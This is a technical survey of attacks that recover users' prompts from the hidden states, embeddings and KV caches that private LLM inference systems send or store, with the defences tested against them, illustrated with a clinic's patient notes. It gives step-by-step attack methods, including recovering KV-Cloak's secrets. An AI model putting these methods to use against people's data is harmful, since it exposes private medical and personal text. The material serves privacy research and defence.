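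A toy model has three tokens, "mass", "malignant" and "benign", with values 4, 2 and 1. Each state is a single number, the token's value plus half the previous state, so the note "mass benign" gives the states 4 and 3. The lookup can't identify the second token, because 3 is halfway between the values of "malignant" and "mass". Matching identifies both tokens by running candidates through the model. One-token prompts give 4, 2 and 1, so the first token is "mass". Adding each candidate after "mass" gives 6, 4 and 3, so the second token is "benign".

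The maximum number of trials grows in proportion to the length of the prompt. With Qwen3.8-27B's vocabulary of 248,320 tokens, recovering a 100-token prompt takes at most $248{,}320 \times 100$, or about 24.8 million, trials. Testing whole prompts instead would take up to $248{,}320^{100}$ trials, roughly $10^{539}$.

Thomas and colleagues further reduced the number of trials by using a language model to rank the candidates from most to least likely to come next. Their attack tested about 100 tokens per position on average, so a 100-token prompt would take about 10,000 trials. Ranking the candidates and reusing earlier computation cut the time for a 50-token prompt from many hours to about two minutes.

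The attack works only if the adversary has the model's weights and each token's state doesn't depend on later tokens. In some older models, such as BERT, every token influences every other, so even the first token's state depends on the whole text and the adversary can't recover the tokens one at a time.

### Accuracy by layer

The adversary's own run rarely reproduces a state exactly, because graphics processors add numbers in varying order, which changes the rounding. Thomas and colleagues therefore accept the first candidate whose distance falls below a threshold, or the closest candidate if none does. They tuned the threshold on 50 prompts and then attacked 1,000 others, taken from web pages newer than the models' training data and cut to at most 50 tokens. The table gives the share of prompts they recovered without error, first from ordinary states and then from states they had shuffled.

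| Layer | Gemma-2-2B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-2B, shuffled | Llama-3.1-8B, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 99.9% | 98.4% |
| 6 | 100% | 100% | 99.5% | 97.8% |
| 11 | 100% | 100% | 99.5% | 98.9% |
| 16 | 100% | 100% | 99.2% | 98.8% |
| 21 | 100% | 99.9% | 99.1% | 98.0% |
| 26 | 100% | 99.7% | 99.0% | 97.6% |

Running more layers on the clinic's device gave essentially no protection. The few errors came mostly from stray line breaks and hyphens, or from accidental repetitions such as "the price price was high". In these cases the ranking put a wrong token early in the list, and that token's state happened to fall inside the threshold. Searching the full vocabulary would avoid such errors but take longer.

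A consultation note is longer than 50 tokens, but Thomas and colleagues report that small trials with more than 200 tokens went equally well. If errors fell at random at the worst rate for ordinary states, about 94% of 1,000-token notes would be recovered without error.

### Shuffled states

A vector of 1,000 numbers has about $10^{2567}$ possible orders, too many to try one by one. Thomas and colleagues tested three kinds of shuffle: reordering the vectors, reordering the numbers inside each vector, and doing both. The last two columns of the table show the results for doing both.

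The adversary can undo a shuffle of the vectors by comparing each candidate's state with all the states it has received. In the toy model, suppose the server receives 3 and 4 in an unknown order. A one-token prompt can produce 4 but never 3, so 4 belongs to the first token. The adversary sets that state aside and matches the next token against the rest. This requires states to be distinct across positions as well as at each position. The toy model doesn't meet this requirement, because "malignant" after "mass" also gives 4, but such coincidences are rare in real models because each state has thousands of numbers.

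To get around a shuffle inside each vector, the adversary sorts the numbers in the candidate vector and the received vector before comparing them. *Breaking Permutation Security in LLM Inference*, by Pal, Choi and colleagues, gives the example of a candidate (0.3, −0.5, 0.6, 0.1) and a received vector (0.6, −0.5, 0.1, 0.3). Both sort to (−0.5, 0.1, 0.3, 0.6), so they match. Every shuffle of the same numbers sorts to the same list, so neither a large number of possible shuffles nor a new shuffle for every vector prevents the match.

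*PermLLM* (2024), a system that relies on shuffles of this kind, considered that an adversary might enumerate inputs and compare them with the shuffled values. It treated this as a concern only under extreme conditions because it would take exponential computing power. Vocabulary matching refutes that estimate. But *PermLLM* also says that the shuffled values go to the user, not to the company that provides the model, so only the user, who wrote the prompt, could run the attack.

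Thomas and colleagues did not break a shuffle that can move any number to any place in any vector, which would leave no separate states to match. (A secret shuffle that the clinic uses again and again gives the adversary other ways in.)

### Noise

They also tried to disrupt their own attack on Gemma-2-2B by adding random noise to the token embeddings, putting a random vector before the prompt, and storing the model's weights less precisely. The next table gives the ROUGE-L similarity between the original prompt and the reconstruction, at whichever layer the attack did best. The last column compares the protected model's score on LiveBench, a general test of ability, with the unprotected model's score.

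| Defence | Ordinary states | Shuffled both ways | Model's performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 1.00 | 100% |
| Noise, standard deviation 0.01 | 0.93 | 0.07 | 101.4% |
| Noise, standard deviation 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.01 | 5.8% |
| Random vector in front | 0.93 | 0.19 | 102.9% |
| 8-bit weights | 0.89 | 0.73 | 97.6% |
| 4-bit weights | 0.88 | 0.71 | 92.2% |

On unshuffled states, noise strong enough to ruin the model's performance still left most of the prompt readable. Light noise combined with a shuffle protected the prompt far better, with no measurable loss of performance. The reconstruction scored 0.07, while the right words in random order would score about 0.2, so the attack recovered almost nothing. Shuffling probably removes information that helps the attack tolerate noise, such as each state's position in the sequence and the order of the numbers in its vector.

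This is the most promising defence in the experiment, but the one attack that failed against it wasn't designed for noise. Thomas and colleagues say that resisting their attack is necessary for security but not sufficient, and that an extended version might succeed.

### Searching for the whole prompt at once

Other attacks don't test tokens in order. *Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (Dong, Meng and colleagues, 2025) considers an operator or a safety auditor who sees the states from a known layer. Two of its four attacks require the weights and work like the search for a picture, but the adversary adjusts input vectors instead of pixels, then looks up the closest rows in the embedding table.

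The simpler version adjusts the vectors directly. It recovered over half of the short test prompts exactly from layer 2 of Llama-2-7B, but only 6% from layer 8, because small changes to the input cause enormous and unstable changes after several layers. The other version represents each vector as a mixture of 4,096 fixed directions computed from the embedding table and adjusts only the proportions, within limits, which keeps the search stable. An older method, which assigned an adjustable weight to every token in the vocabulary, recovered nothing even at layer 2.

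The table covers 479 prompts of up to 63 tokens. Token match is an F1 score that combines the share of original tokens that appear in the reconstruction with the share of reconstructed tokens that appear in the original.

| What the adversary used | Token match | Prompts recovered exactly |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 2 of 32, direct version | 88.2% | 52.6% |
| Layer 8, fixed directions | 82.6% | 48.2% |
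| Layer 16, fixed directions | 69.1% | 31.7% |
| Layer 24, fixed directions | 75.3% | 27.4% |
| Layer 32, fixed directions | 56.0% | 4.0% |
| The model's logits, with an earlier attack | 75.2% | 25.4% |

These scores fall with depth, whereas vocabulary matching stayed near 100%. The two teams used different models and texts, but the gap is large enough to suggest that the scores fall because the search gets harder, not because information is lost. In the last row, an attack that saw only the logits recovered a quarter of these short prompts word for word, which matters for any transform that hides the states but keeps the output accurate.

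The attack with fixed directions did better on long medical prompts than on the short prompts. Dong and colleagues took the 25 longest prompts from each of two medical datasets and attacked the middle layer of Llama-3-8B. With the best settings, token match was 97.9% for descriptions of mental-health problems and 96.7% for general symptom descriptions. One reconstruction of the longest prompt, which had 4,112 tokens, reached 86.9%. The search reproduced none of these long prompts exactly, but many of its mistakes were near-synonyms, such as "boyfriend" for "friend", which would do little to protect a patient.

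The results depend heavily on the settings. In another configuration, token match on the mental-health prompts fell to 78.5%. An adversary wouldn't have the true text to compare results with when choosing settings, but could tune them on its own prompts.

### Learning to read the states

Even if a clinic sends states from a model or a transform that the adversary can't inspect, the adversary can learn to translate them into text if it can run its own prompts through the system and collect the resulting states. Dong and colleagues trained a small translation model, T5, on about 9,500 general-purpose prompts and their states. On medical prompts of around 1,000 tokens, its token match was 81.6%. It did badly on programming questions, which were unlike its training data, and sometimes left out whole sentences. An omission could be worse for the adversary than a few garbled words, because nothing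 shows that a sentence is missing.

This translator also worked when the states were damaged. When Dong and colleagues had the client set a random 70% of each state's numbers to zero, Llama-3-8B scored close to chance on a four-option exam, but the reconstructions still scored above 70 out of 100 for similarity of meaning. Adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to the embeddings cut the exam score below 40% and hardly affected the reconstructions.

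The same amount of noise did not measurably harm Gemma in Thomas and colleagues' experiment. The two models' embedding vectors probably differ in scale, so a noise level that is mild for one may be severe for the other. Noise defeated Dong and colleagues' search with fixed directions, and they suggest cleaning the states before searching.

Luo, Yu and Xiao (2025) used a simpler learned attack in *Prompt Inference Attack on Distributed Large Language Model Inference Frameworks*. They consider a network of volunteers' computers, each running a few layers of a large model. One volunteer is the adversary, who doesn't hold the whole model but can submit prompts like any other user.

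They noticed that a token's state depends mostly on the token itself. When they ran "Look at the dog sitting on the floor" and the same sentence with "cat" through the first layer of a model, the states differed greatly at the fourth word and only slightly afterwards. States for the same token therefore form clusters, even when the preceding text varies, so the adversary can train a classifier to predict a token from a single state. Because the classifier handles each state separately, an error at one position doesn't spread to the next, and prompts can be any length.

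Luo and colleagues gave their adversary progressively less to work with:

- With unlimited queries and example text of the same kind as the victim's, the classifier named more than 90% of tokens correctly. About 200 examples of each token were enough.
- With example text of a different kind, accuracy could drop sharply. A classifier trained on Wikipedia states from layer 32 of GPT-2 scored 98% on Wikipedia and 61% on a set of questions and answers, mainly because about a quarter of the tokens in the second set were missing from its training data. The adversary can fix this by making up random sequences that end in the missing tokens. Accuracy then rose above 90% again.
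- With no example text and as few as one query per token in the vocabulary, accuracy was mostly above 50%. The adversary first labels the states it is most sure of, trains a classifier on them, and lets a language model fill the gaps.

The last adversary recovered fewer tokens at deeper layers. On GPT-2, simply picking the nearest cluster recovered 77% of tokens at layer 2, 45% at layer 10 and 11% at layer 30.

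For Qwen3.8-27B, one example of every token would come to 248,320 tokens, and 200 examples of each would come to about 50 million. An adversary with a copy of a clinic's transform could generate either amount. But if the transform depends on a secret key that changes with each request, the adversary's examples come from a different key, and their clusters may not match the clinic's.

### Can two prompts share a hidden state?

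Matching would fail if many prompts led to the same state, but Thomas and colleagues found almost no such collisions. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) gives a mathematical reason to expect none. A function is injective if different inputs always produce different outputs.

The argument fixes two different prompts, $x$ and $x'$, and treats the distance between their states as a function of the model's weights $\theta$:

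$$D(\theta) = \lVert h(x; \theta) - h(x'; \theta) \rVert^2$$

If the model consists of sufficiently smooth functions, $D$ is either zero for all weights or zero only on a set of weights with no volume. For example, the polynomial $\theta^2 - 3\theta + 2$ is zero only at 1 and 2, and a random real number has zero probability of being exactly 1 or 2. Some choice of weights gives the two prompts different states, so $D$ isn't zero everywhere, and randomly chosen starting weights have zero probability of giving the prompts the same state. The same holds for all pairs of prompts up to a given length, because there are finitely many, and it remains true after a finite number of ordinary training steps.

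*Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) points out that transformers aren't strictly invertible, because their layers can send different vectors to the same result. This is compatible with the claim that transformers are injective, because that claim holds only for inputs made of real tokens. Squaring, for example, sends both 3 and −3 to 9, but if the only permitted inputs are 1, 2 and 3, then 9 must have come from 3.

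The theorem assumes exact arithmetic and doesn't establish how far apart two states are. They could differ by less than a computer's rounding error, which would make them the same in practice. Experiments like those of Thomas and colleagues provide the evidence that real states stay far enough apart to tell them apart.

The theorem also doesn't apply to states with random noise, because two prompts can then produce the same noisy state by chance. With a secret key, the server receives $T(h(x), k)$, and one prompt under one key can give the same result as another prompt under a different key. An adversary who can't run $T$ with the right key can't generate the candidates to compare. OSNIP's key gave it some protection of this kind when Cao and colleagues tested candidate tokens in the model. But a key that only rearranges the numbers in a state isn't enough, because an adversary can undo the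 rearrangement by sorting.

### One vector for the whole text

The last state in a prompt depends on every token, so if the theorem holds, that one vector determines the entire text. But an adversary with only the last state has no intermediate states to check partial guesses against, so vocabulary matching reverts to a search over whole prompts.

A sentence embedding represents a whole text as a single vector, usually for search. Attacks on these embeddings usually rely on a trained decoder, and the best-known example is a 2023 paper by John Morris and colleagues, "Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text." Hidden states are harder to attack in one respect because, as Dong and colleagues note, they serve the model's next computation, whereas sentence embeddings are designed to capture meaning. But there is one hidden state per token, so the adversary can work through a long prompt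 piece by piece. Luo and colleagues say that decoders for sentence embeddings are typically limited to short texts, in one case fewer than 15 tokens.

### Defences against inversion

*Defense Against Prompt Inversion Attacks* (June 2026) proposes privacy adapters, small trained networks that suppress privacy-sensitive information during split inference. The paper claims strong privacy with minimal loss of usefulness and little delay, and concludes that practical protection needs learned transformations suited to the task.

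How much an adapter can protect depends on whether the adversary has it. If an adapter $A$ has no key and adds no noise, a model holder with a copy can compute $A(\psi_l(\hat{x}_1, \dots, \hat{x}_{i-1}, v))$ for every candidate $v$ and match as before. The attack fails only where $A$ gives several candidates nearly the same state. An adapter for a narrow task could do this often. A service that only sorts messages by department doesn't need the patient's exact age, so "58" and "85" could share a state. But a model that summarises the note has to distinguish the two ages, so the adversary can too. An adapter's privacy figures would therefore be most informative if the attacker in the test ran vocabulary matching with the adapter's weights.

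Thomas and colleagues propose a different defence in *Hidden No More*, called Cascade, which splits the states by position among several servers so that no server sees the full sequence. They report that it is efficient and resists both vocabulary matching and earlier attacks. They work for Ritual, the company developing Cascade.

The gaps make matching take much more computation. A server with the first and fourth states but not the second and third has to test the second, third and fourth tokens together, which for Qwen3.8-27B means $248{,}320^3$, or about $1.5 \times 10^{16}$, combinations. If a language model could narrow each position to 100 likely tokens, though, there would be only a million, so the gaps have to be long. A server might instead use a classifier like Luo and colleagues', which needs no earlier tokens, to recover a token from each state it holds. A third of the words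 in a consultation note may be enough to reveal the diagnosis. As with PrivDFS, the servers must also not pool what they receive.

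## Secret rotations and shuffles that the adversary does not know

An adversary who can run the transform on candidate tokens can usually find the right ones, so the transform needs a secret key. OSNIP feeds its key to a trained network. A simpler design uses a secret matrix as the key. The user multiplies each vector by the matrix, and a matching change to the model's weights cancels the multiplication, so the answer stays exactly the same.

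### How a secret matrix cancels out

Much of the arithmetic in a language model consists of multiplying a vector $h$ by a weight matrix $W$. Let the user pick a secret orthogonal matrix $Q$, meaning one that rotates or reflects vectors without changing their lengths. Its transpose $Q^\top$, which swaps rows and columns, undoes it. The user sends $hQ$, the server holds $Q^\top W$ instead of $W$, and the product is

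$$(hQ)(Q^\top W) = h(QQ^\top)W = hW$$

For example, take $h = (2, 3)$ and

$$Q = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ -1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \quad W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \quad Q^\top W = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & -1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

The user sends $hQ = (-3, 2)$. The server multiplies this by $Q^\top W$ and gets $(2, 7)$, which equals $hW$. A rotation in 5,120 dimensions takes about 13 million independent numbers to specify, so nobody could guess it.

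The server doesn't have to guess if the model is open-weight. It knows $W$ because the developer published it, and it holds $Q^\top W$ because it computes with it. If $W$ is invertible, then

$$(Q^\top W)W^{-1} = Q^\top$$

In the example, the calculation recovers the secret matrix exactly, and multiplying $(-3, 2)$ by that matrix gives back $(2, 3)$. A real weight matrix may not be invertible, but several matrices in each layer act on the same vector, so they include the same $Q^\top$ as a factor and the server can combine them. If $Q$ only shuffles the coordinates, the server can match each row of the altered matrix to a row of the public one.

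Belikov and Fedotov (2026), in *Good-Enough LLM Obfuscation (GELO)*, find this flaw in two published systems. In STIP, a model owner shuffles its private weights with the user's secret and hands them to a third party to run. An adversary can solve the equation only with the original weights, which are public for an open-weight model. KV-Shield shuffles the weights of the attention layers, where tokens exchange information, and fails in the same way.

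### Changing the weights on both sides

A designer can add a second secret, $R$, on the other side of $W$, so that the server holds $\hat{W} = Q^\top W R$. The server's result is $hWR$, which is still scrambled when it reaches the next step. The second secret makes the equation harder to solve. With ordinary numbers, $6 = q \times 3$ gives $q = 2$, but $12 = q \times 3 \times r$ determines only the product $qr = 4$.

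The difficulty is that a model has to compare some of its vectors. In attention, each token's query vector meets the other tokens' key vectors in a dot product, so both must carry the same secret $R$, or the scores come out wrong. The server can exploit this by multiplying the two altered matrices together:

$$\hat{W}_q \hat{W}_k^\top = Q^\top W_q R R^\top W_k^\top Q = Q^\top (W_q W_k^\top) Q$$

$R$ no longer appears. If the server knows $W_q$ and $W_k$ exactly, it can usually find $Q$. The symmetric part of $W_q W_k^\top$ has perpendicular eigenvectors, and a rotation turns them without changing their eigenvalues. The server can therefore match eigenvalues to pair each eigenvector with its rotated version, up to sign, and use the rest of the matrix to determine nearly all the signs.

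*Privacy from Symmetry* (June 2026) avoids this by making sure that the server doesn't know the weights exactly. Its system, ConjFormer, works as follows:

1. The client takes a public model and fine-tunes it, meaning that it continues the training on text of its own.
2. The client keeps the fine-tuned embedding table and the final layer that produces logits. It multiplies all the other weight matrices by secrets on both sides and uploads them.
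3. For each prompt, the client looks up the embeddings, rotates them and sends them. The server returns a rotated hidden state, which the client rotates back and turns into the next token.

Models usually rescale each coordinate of a vector by its own factor between layers. This doesn't work on rotated vectors because rotation mixes the coordinates, so the model needs one design change: ConjFormer uses a single factor for the whole vector. With this change, perplexity was at most 2% worse than the ordinary version's for Llama 3.2 1B and three sizes of GPT-2 trained from scratch, and within 1% after fine-tuning on medical abstracts.

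The researchers then attacked the fine-tuned models. Against ConjFormer, they tried to align the uploaded weights with the public ones, including by using the multiplication that removes $R$. The table gives the share of tokens for which the right answer was among the adversary's ten best guesses.

| Model | Lookup, no rotation | Best alignment attack on ConjFormer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 35.8% | 1.0% |
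| GPT-2 Medium | 39.3% | 1.0% |
| GPT-2 Large | 38.0% | 0.0% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.8% | 1.3% |

These results depend on the fine-tuning. A rotation preserves the length of every vector, and the researchers found that token vectors have distinct lengths, so an adversary could identify nearly 100% of tokens by length alone if the embedding table were not fine-tuned. They chose a high learning rate to move the weights well away from the public ones, which also explains why the lookup did so badly on the unrotated Llama model.

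ConjFormer therefore protects the client from an operator who holds a model closely related to the client's, which is a weaker adversary than one who holds the client's model itself. A clinic would have to do the fine-tuning on machines it trusts, which takes more computing power than running the model. It could then run inference cheaply on any server.

*Privacy from Symmetry* offers no proof of security and says that stronger attacks may exist, especially if the client reuses its key or the adversary knows some of the plaintext. The server still sees the lengths of the vectors, the distances between them, repeated tokens and the attention scores. In the Llama version, a token has the same rotated vector wherever it appears, so a fixed rotation works like a substitution cipher, which always replaces a word with the same code word. The server could record the attention scores that each rotated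 vector produces as a fingerprint and try to match it to the public vocabulary. The client can make earlier records useless by fine-tuning again, which changes the fingerprints.

### What a transform leaves unchanged

An invariant is a quantity that a transform doesn't change, such as a vector's length under a rotation. Lin and colleagues showed in their 2024 attack how much a single invariant can reveal.

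Their target was SentinelLMs, in which the user hashes each token with a secret key, shuffles the rows of the embedding table, and changes each row $e$ by a "glide reflection":

$$e' = e - 2\,\frac{e \cdot l}{l \cdot l}\, l + t$$

The published software fills the vector $l$ with one random number repeated in every position, and does the same for $t$. The formula then reduces to $e' = e - 2\bar{e} + b$, where $\bar{e}$ is the average of the numbers in $e$ and $b$ is the number repeated in $t$. This adds the same amount to every coordinate, so the differences between coordinates don't change. With $b = 0.5$, for example, (1, 4, 7) becomes (−6.5, −3.5, −0.5), and each number is still 3 more than the one before.

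The attack replaces every vector, public and protected, with the differences between its neighbouring numbers, then runs an ordinary nearest-neighbour lookup. It recovered 100% of tokens from three kinds of model on every task, even after ten rounds of glide reflection and further fine-tuning, whereas the lookup without the differences had recovered almost none. Lin and colleagues also tried random numbers in every position of $l$ and $t$, which removes the invariant, but the model's accuracy fell to nearly 50%.

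They proposed two requirements for any secret transform of an embedding table. The adversary shouldn't be able to find an invariant, and the transform should satisfy $(k, \epsilon)$-anonymity. This means that each token belongs to a group of at least $k$ tokens whose protected vectors look alike. For any two tokens $i$ and $j$ in the group and any set $S$ of possible outputs,

$$\Pr[\mathcal{P}(e_i) \in S] \le e^{\epsilon}\, \Pr[\mathcal{P}(e_j) \in S]$$

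where $\mathcal{P}$ is the randomised transform. With $\epsilon = 0.1$, no output can be more than about 10.5% likelier for one token in the group than for another. Lin and colleagues believed that both requirements were necessary, and they had not shown that they were sufficient.

Lin, Yang and colleagues (2025) built *ObfusLM*, a system based on $(k, \epsilon)$-anonymity. They claimed provable security against attacks that decode embeddings, with a resistance rate of nearly 80%, and 10% better task performance than earlier systems.

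In August 2026, *DeepInvert* reported a much stronger attack. The adversary doesn't know the client's secrets, so it imitates the obfuscation:

1. It obfuscates text of its own, using random secrets that it makes up, and trains a network to name the original tokens.
2. It runs the network on the client's protected vectors and treats the best guesses as provisional answers.
3. It hides some of the vectors and trains the network to give consistent guesses for the same text.
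4. It alternates between its own examples and the client's.

The attack works better when its network learns from the client's vectors, because a network trained only on imitations overfits to the made-up secrets. The table shows the share of tokens that three attacks recovered from ObfusLM.

| Text and model | Earlier search attack | Earlier trained network | DeepInvert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, RoBERTa, $\epsilon = 0.1$ | 16.4% | 26.2% | 73.5% |
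| Medical questions, Llama 3 8B, $\epsilon = 1$ | 21.6% | 45.7% | 80.4% |
| Sensitive tokens in the medical questions | 20.5% | 34.5% | 76.9% |

In one emergency-department case, DeepInvert recovered the patient's age and sex, her depressive disorder and her treatment with fluoxetine. It got her pulse wrong and replaced nausea with diarrhoea.

These results don't necessarily contradict the proof. The guarantee limits what one protected vector reveals about one token, but the adversary has the whole sentence. If "fluoxetine" shares a group with several unrelated words, the adversary can often tell from the rest of the sentence which one fits.

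### AloePri's coded vocabulary

Yu Lin, the first author of both the 2024 attack and ObfusLM, also led the next design. Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Privacy-Preserving LLM Inference via Covariant Obfuscation*, describe AloePri, a system that changes the input and the weights together so that the changes cancel. They published it in March 2026. The client prepares the model once:

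1. It draws a secret permutation of the vocabulary, which acts as a code book that replaces every token with another one.
2. It adds random noise to the embedding table and the final layer, and reorders both to match the code book.
3. It multiplies the weight matrices throughout the model by secret matrices on both sides, and uploads the result.

The server's embedding table is then

$$\tilde{W} = \Pi\,(W_e + \alpha\mathcal{E})\,\hat{P}$$

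where $W_e$ is the public table, $\Pi$ is the permutation, $\alpha\mathcal{E}$ is the noise and $\hat{P}$ is a secret matrix. Because of the noise, the server's table wouldn't equal the public one even if the adversary undid $\Pi$ and $\hat{P}$. The noise has the same purpose as ConjFormer's fine-tuning, and the client doesn't have to train anything.

To use the model, the client replaces each token with its code word and sends the result as text. The reply comes back in the same code, which hides the answer that most transforms leave readable. The code also stops the operator from adding a plain question after the clinic's note, because the uploaded model works only with coded tokens. The server can use standard software, and Lin and colleagues report that the model runs as fast as it does on plain text.

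The AloePri paper reports that the method reduced accuracy by between 0% and 3.5% on DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus, which has 671 billion parameters. Several published attacks recovered fewer than 5% of the tokens. In the paper's tests, some earlier transforms reduced accuracy by more than 30% and still let attacks recover more than half the tokens.

Lin and colleagues prove an upper bound on how much AloePri leaks, and that changing the weights gives a stronger guarantee than changing the input alone. They say they aim for adjustable security against "constrained attackers in real-world scenarios", and don't claim that AloePri withstands the worst case.

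A fixed code book always gives a token the same code word, so in a note that says "no evidence of malignancy, no evidence of metastasis", the same three code words appear twice. Over thousands of notes, the operator can count how often each code word appears and which others appear near it. Lin and colleagues include frequency counting among the attacks they consider, and clients could make it harder by replacing some tokens at random before coding them. But a chosen-input adversary wouldn't need to count, because it could send each token through the client's software once and record every code word. An adversary who knew the text of some notes could recover part of the code book.

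### Shuffled KV caches

The clearest demonstration of the danger of reusing secrets comes from a related problem, protecting the data a language model stores while it generates text. Each new token draws on the earlier ones, so every attention layer computes a key and a value for each token. The key determines how strongly later tokens draw on that token, and the value is the content they take from it. Neither changes once computed, so the serving software keeps them in a KV cache instead of recomputing them. To save space and time, the software often copies blocks of the cache to other storage or shares them between requests.

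Anyone who can read those blocks can read the prompt. In the first layer of many models, the value for token $t$ depends only on the token and the public weights:

$$v(t) = W_V N(E[t]) + \beta_V$$

Here $E[t]$ is the token's row in the embedding table, $N$ rescales it, and $W_V$ and $\beta_V$ are weights. An adversary can compute $v(t)$ for every token in the vocabulary and then look up each stored vector in the resulting dictionary.

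KV-Cloak is a defence that scrambles blocks before storage and unscrambles them when the model needs them. The serving software holds the secrets, and the adversary is someone who can read the storage, such as the operator of the infrastructure. Yi, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *When Shuffling Fails*, broke it in November 2026. KV-Cloak stores a block of $b$ tokens as

$$C = SP(VM + A)$$

where:

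- $V$ has one row for each token, containing its value vector.
- $M$ is a secret rotation of the numbers within each row. In the published software, it rotates the numbers in pairs, each pair by its own angle.
- $A$ is zero except for one row, $a$. This row is a marker that helps the software unscramble the block.
- $P$ puts the rows in a random order.
- $S$ is a secret orthogonal matrix that mixes the rows together.

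The software draws a new $P$ for every block but reuses the same $S$, $M$ and $a$. Its designers relied on the number of possible orders, $b!$, which is about 21 trillion for the usual block of 16 tokens.

#### One word, repeated

Yi and colleagues had the adversary send a prompt that repeats a single token. Every row of $V$ is then the same, so reordering the rows has no effect on $V$, and $P$ changes only the position of the marker.

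With $b = 4$, there are $4! = 24$ orders. The marker can end up in only four places, and six of the orders lead to each place, so the adversary sees just four different protected blocks. With $b = 16$, it sees 16 instead of 21 trillion. If the marker is in position $j$, the block is

$$C_j = uw^\top + s_j a^\top$$

where $s_j$ is column $j$ of $S$, $u$ is the sum of all the columns, and $w$ is the repeated token's value vector after the rotation $M$. The part $uw^\top$ is the same in every block.

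The rest is easiest to follow with blocks of two tokens and value vectors of two numbers. Suppose the repeated token's value vector is $v = (1, 3)$, which the adversary can compute from the public model. The adversary collects these two blocks:

$$C_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 5 & 3 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad C_2 = \begin{pmatrix} -1.4 & -1.8 \\ 4.8 & 2.6 \end{pmatrix}$$

It recovers the secrets in five steps:

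1. Subtract one block from the other. The shared part cancels, leaving rows (1.4, 2.8) and (0.2, 0.4). Both are multiples of (1, 2), so $a$ points in that direction. Two columns of an orthogonal matrix always differ by a vector of length $\sqrt{2}$, so the size of the difference, $\sqrt{10}$, is $\sqrt{2}$ times the length of $a$. With the knowledge that the marker's numbers are positive, this gives $a = (1, 2)$.
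2. Remove the marker by multiplying each block by (2, −1), which is perpendicular to $a$. Both blocks give (−1, 7). This is a multiple of $u$, and $u$ has length $\sqrt{2}$, so $u$ is either (−0.2, 1.4) or its negative.
3. Solve for $w$ with $w^\top = (u^\top C_1 - a^\top)/2$. The result is (3, 1). The negative of $u$ would give (−4, −3), which has the wrong length, because rotating $v$ can't change its length.
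4. Subtract $uw^\top$ from each block to find the columns of $S$, which are (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6).
5. Compare $w = (3, 1)$ with $v = (1, 3)$. The angle between them gives the rotation $M$.

The last step works because $M$ rotates the numbers in known pairs. One pair of vectors wouldn't be enough for a completely general rotation. KV-Cloak can also rescale the numbers, but Yi and colleagues adapted the attack to six such settings and still recovered everything.

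The adversary can now read other people's blocks. For each block, it tries the marker in every position, subtracts it, undoes $S$ and $M$, and compares the resulting rows with the dictionary. When the position is right, the rows match real tokens. This takes 16 attempts for each block of 16 tokens, and the shuffled order doesn't matter because the adversary looks up each row separately.

#### Results and conditions

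The adversary must see all 16 versions of the repeated block, which takes about 54 blocks on average. In 100 trials on one model, a 512-token prompt was never enough, a 1,024-token prompt was enough 60 times, and a 2,048-token prompt was enough every time. Computing the secrets then took a second or two.

Yi and colleagues tested the attack on 11 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, in 13 configurations, using 3,000 real user prompts. Decoding on a graphics processor, they recovered every token in every complete block (116,571,072 out of 116,571,072 matches, including repeated tests of the same prompts). The attack also worked on caches from a running copy of vLLM, a common program for serving models.

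The attack recovers a multiset for each block, which gives the tokens and how often each occurs but not their order. To guess the order, Yi and colleagues used a language model to arrange each set of 16 tokens into likely text. This put only 28.6% of tokens in the right position and reproduced one prompt of 602 exactly. Yi and colleagues also report that the reconstructed prompts scored 0.947 out of 1 for similarity in meaning to the originals, but the same tokens in random order scored 0.817, so much of that score comes from the words alone. The words alone may be enough to expose a patient, since a block that contains "insulin", "diabetes" and "58" reveals a lot in any order, although the reconstruction could put "no" next to the wrong symptom.

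Another test checked whether an adversary could use the tokens to identify a particular secret, such as a password, card number or medical record number. In 100 made-up requests, the adversary knew the surrounding text and had a list of 100 candidates that included the right one. The right candidate scored highest in 95 cases and tied with one other in five, so an adversary who breaks ties at random would have an expected accuracy of 97.5%, compared with 1% for guessing. The test doesn't show that the attack can recover a password that isn't on the adversary's list.

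The attack requires that the adversary can read both its own protected blocks and the victim's, and that the software protected both with the same $S$, $M$ and $a$. The published software meets the second condition by default, because it draws these secrets on first use and keeps them. Yi and colleagues didn't measure how often real services share secrets between customers. The attack uses only the first layer, because values in deeper layers depend on more than one token.

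They found the same collapse in two other designs but didn't recover any secrets from either. One is the shuffle of token positions that Thomas and colleagues had already broken by vocabulary matching. The other is *PermLLM*, where the adversary has to sort the numbers in each row before the collapse appears.

KV-Cloak's developers confirmed the vulnerability on 17 November 2026. Yi and colleagues propose replacing KV-Cloak with VEILKV, which encrypts the stored blocks with AES, a standard cipher, and attaches a code that reveals tampering. Each private block is tied to its owner, its request and the current key. Requests that begin with the same public text can still share that part of the cache. VEILKV rejected all 493,640 attempts to alter or misuse blocks, and the model's output did not change.

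VEILKV is slower than KV-Cloak. On Llama 3.1 8B, it took between 103 and 555 milliseconds to protect a prompt's cache, depending on the prompt's length, while KV-Cloak took about 33. VEILKV also protects the cache only in storage, because a trusted component has to decrypt the blocks before the model can use them. It doesn't protect the prompt from an operator who can read the processor's memory while the model runs.

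### Fresh secrets for every request

Changing all of KV-Cloak's secrets cut the adversary's recovery from 100% to 0.4% when it reused its old results. Recovery returned to 100% once the adversary sent a new repeated-token prompt under the new secrets. If every request had its own secrets, the adversary could never run its own prompt under the same secrets as the victim's.

Using a new secret for each request doesn't help if the adversary can recover it from that request alone. A server that holds $W$ and $Q^\top W$ can solve for the new $Q$ each time.

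In systems that change the weights, such as ConjFormer and AloePri, changing the secret would also require the client to upload the whole model again, about 54 gigabytes for 27 billion parameters at two bytes each. For ConjFormer, even this might achieve little, because two uploads of the same fine-tuned weights under different rotations are exact rotated copies of each other. The server could align them as it would align public weights, then convert new traffic into the old coordinates. To prevent this, the client would also need to fine-tune again.

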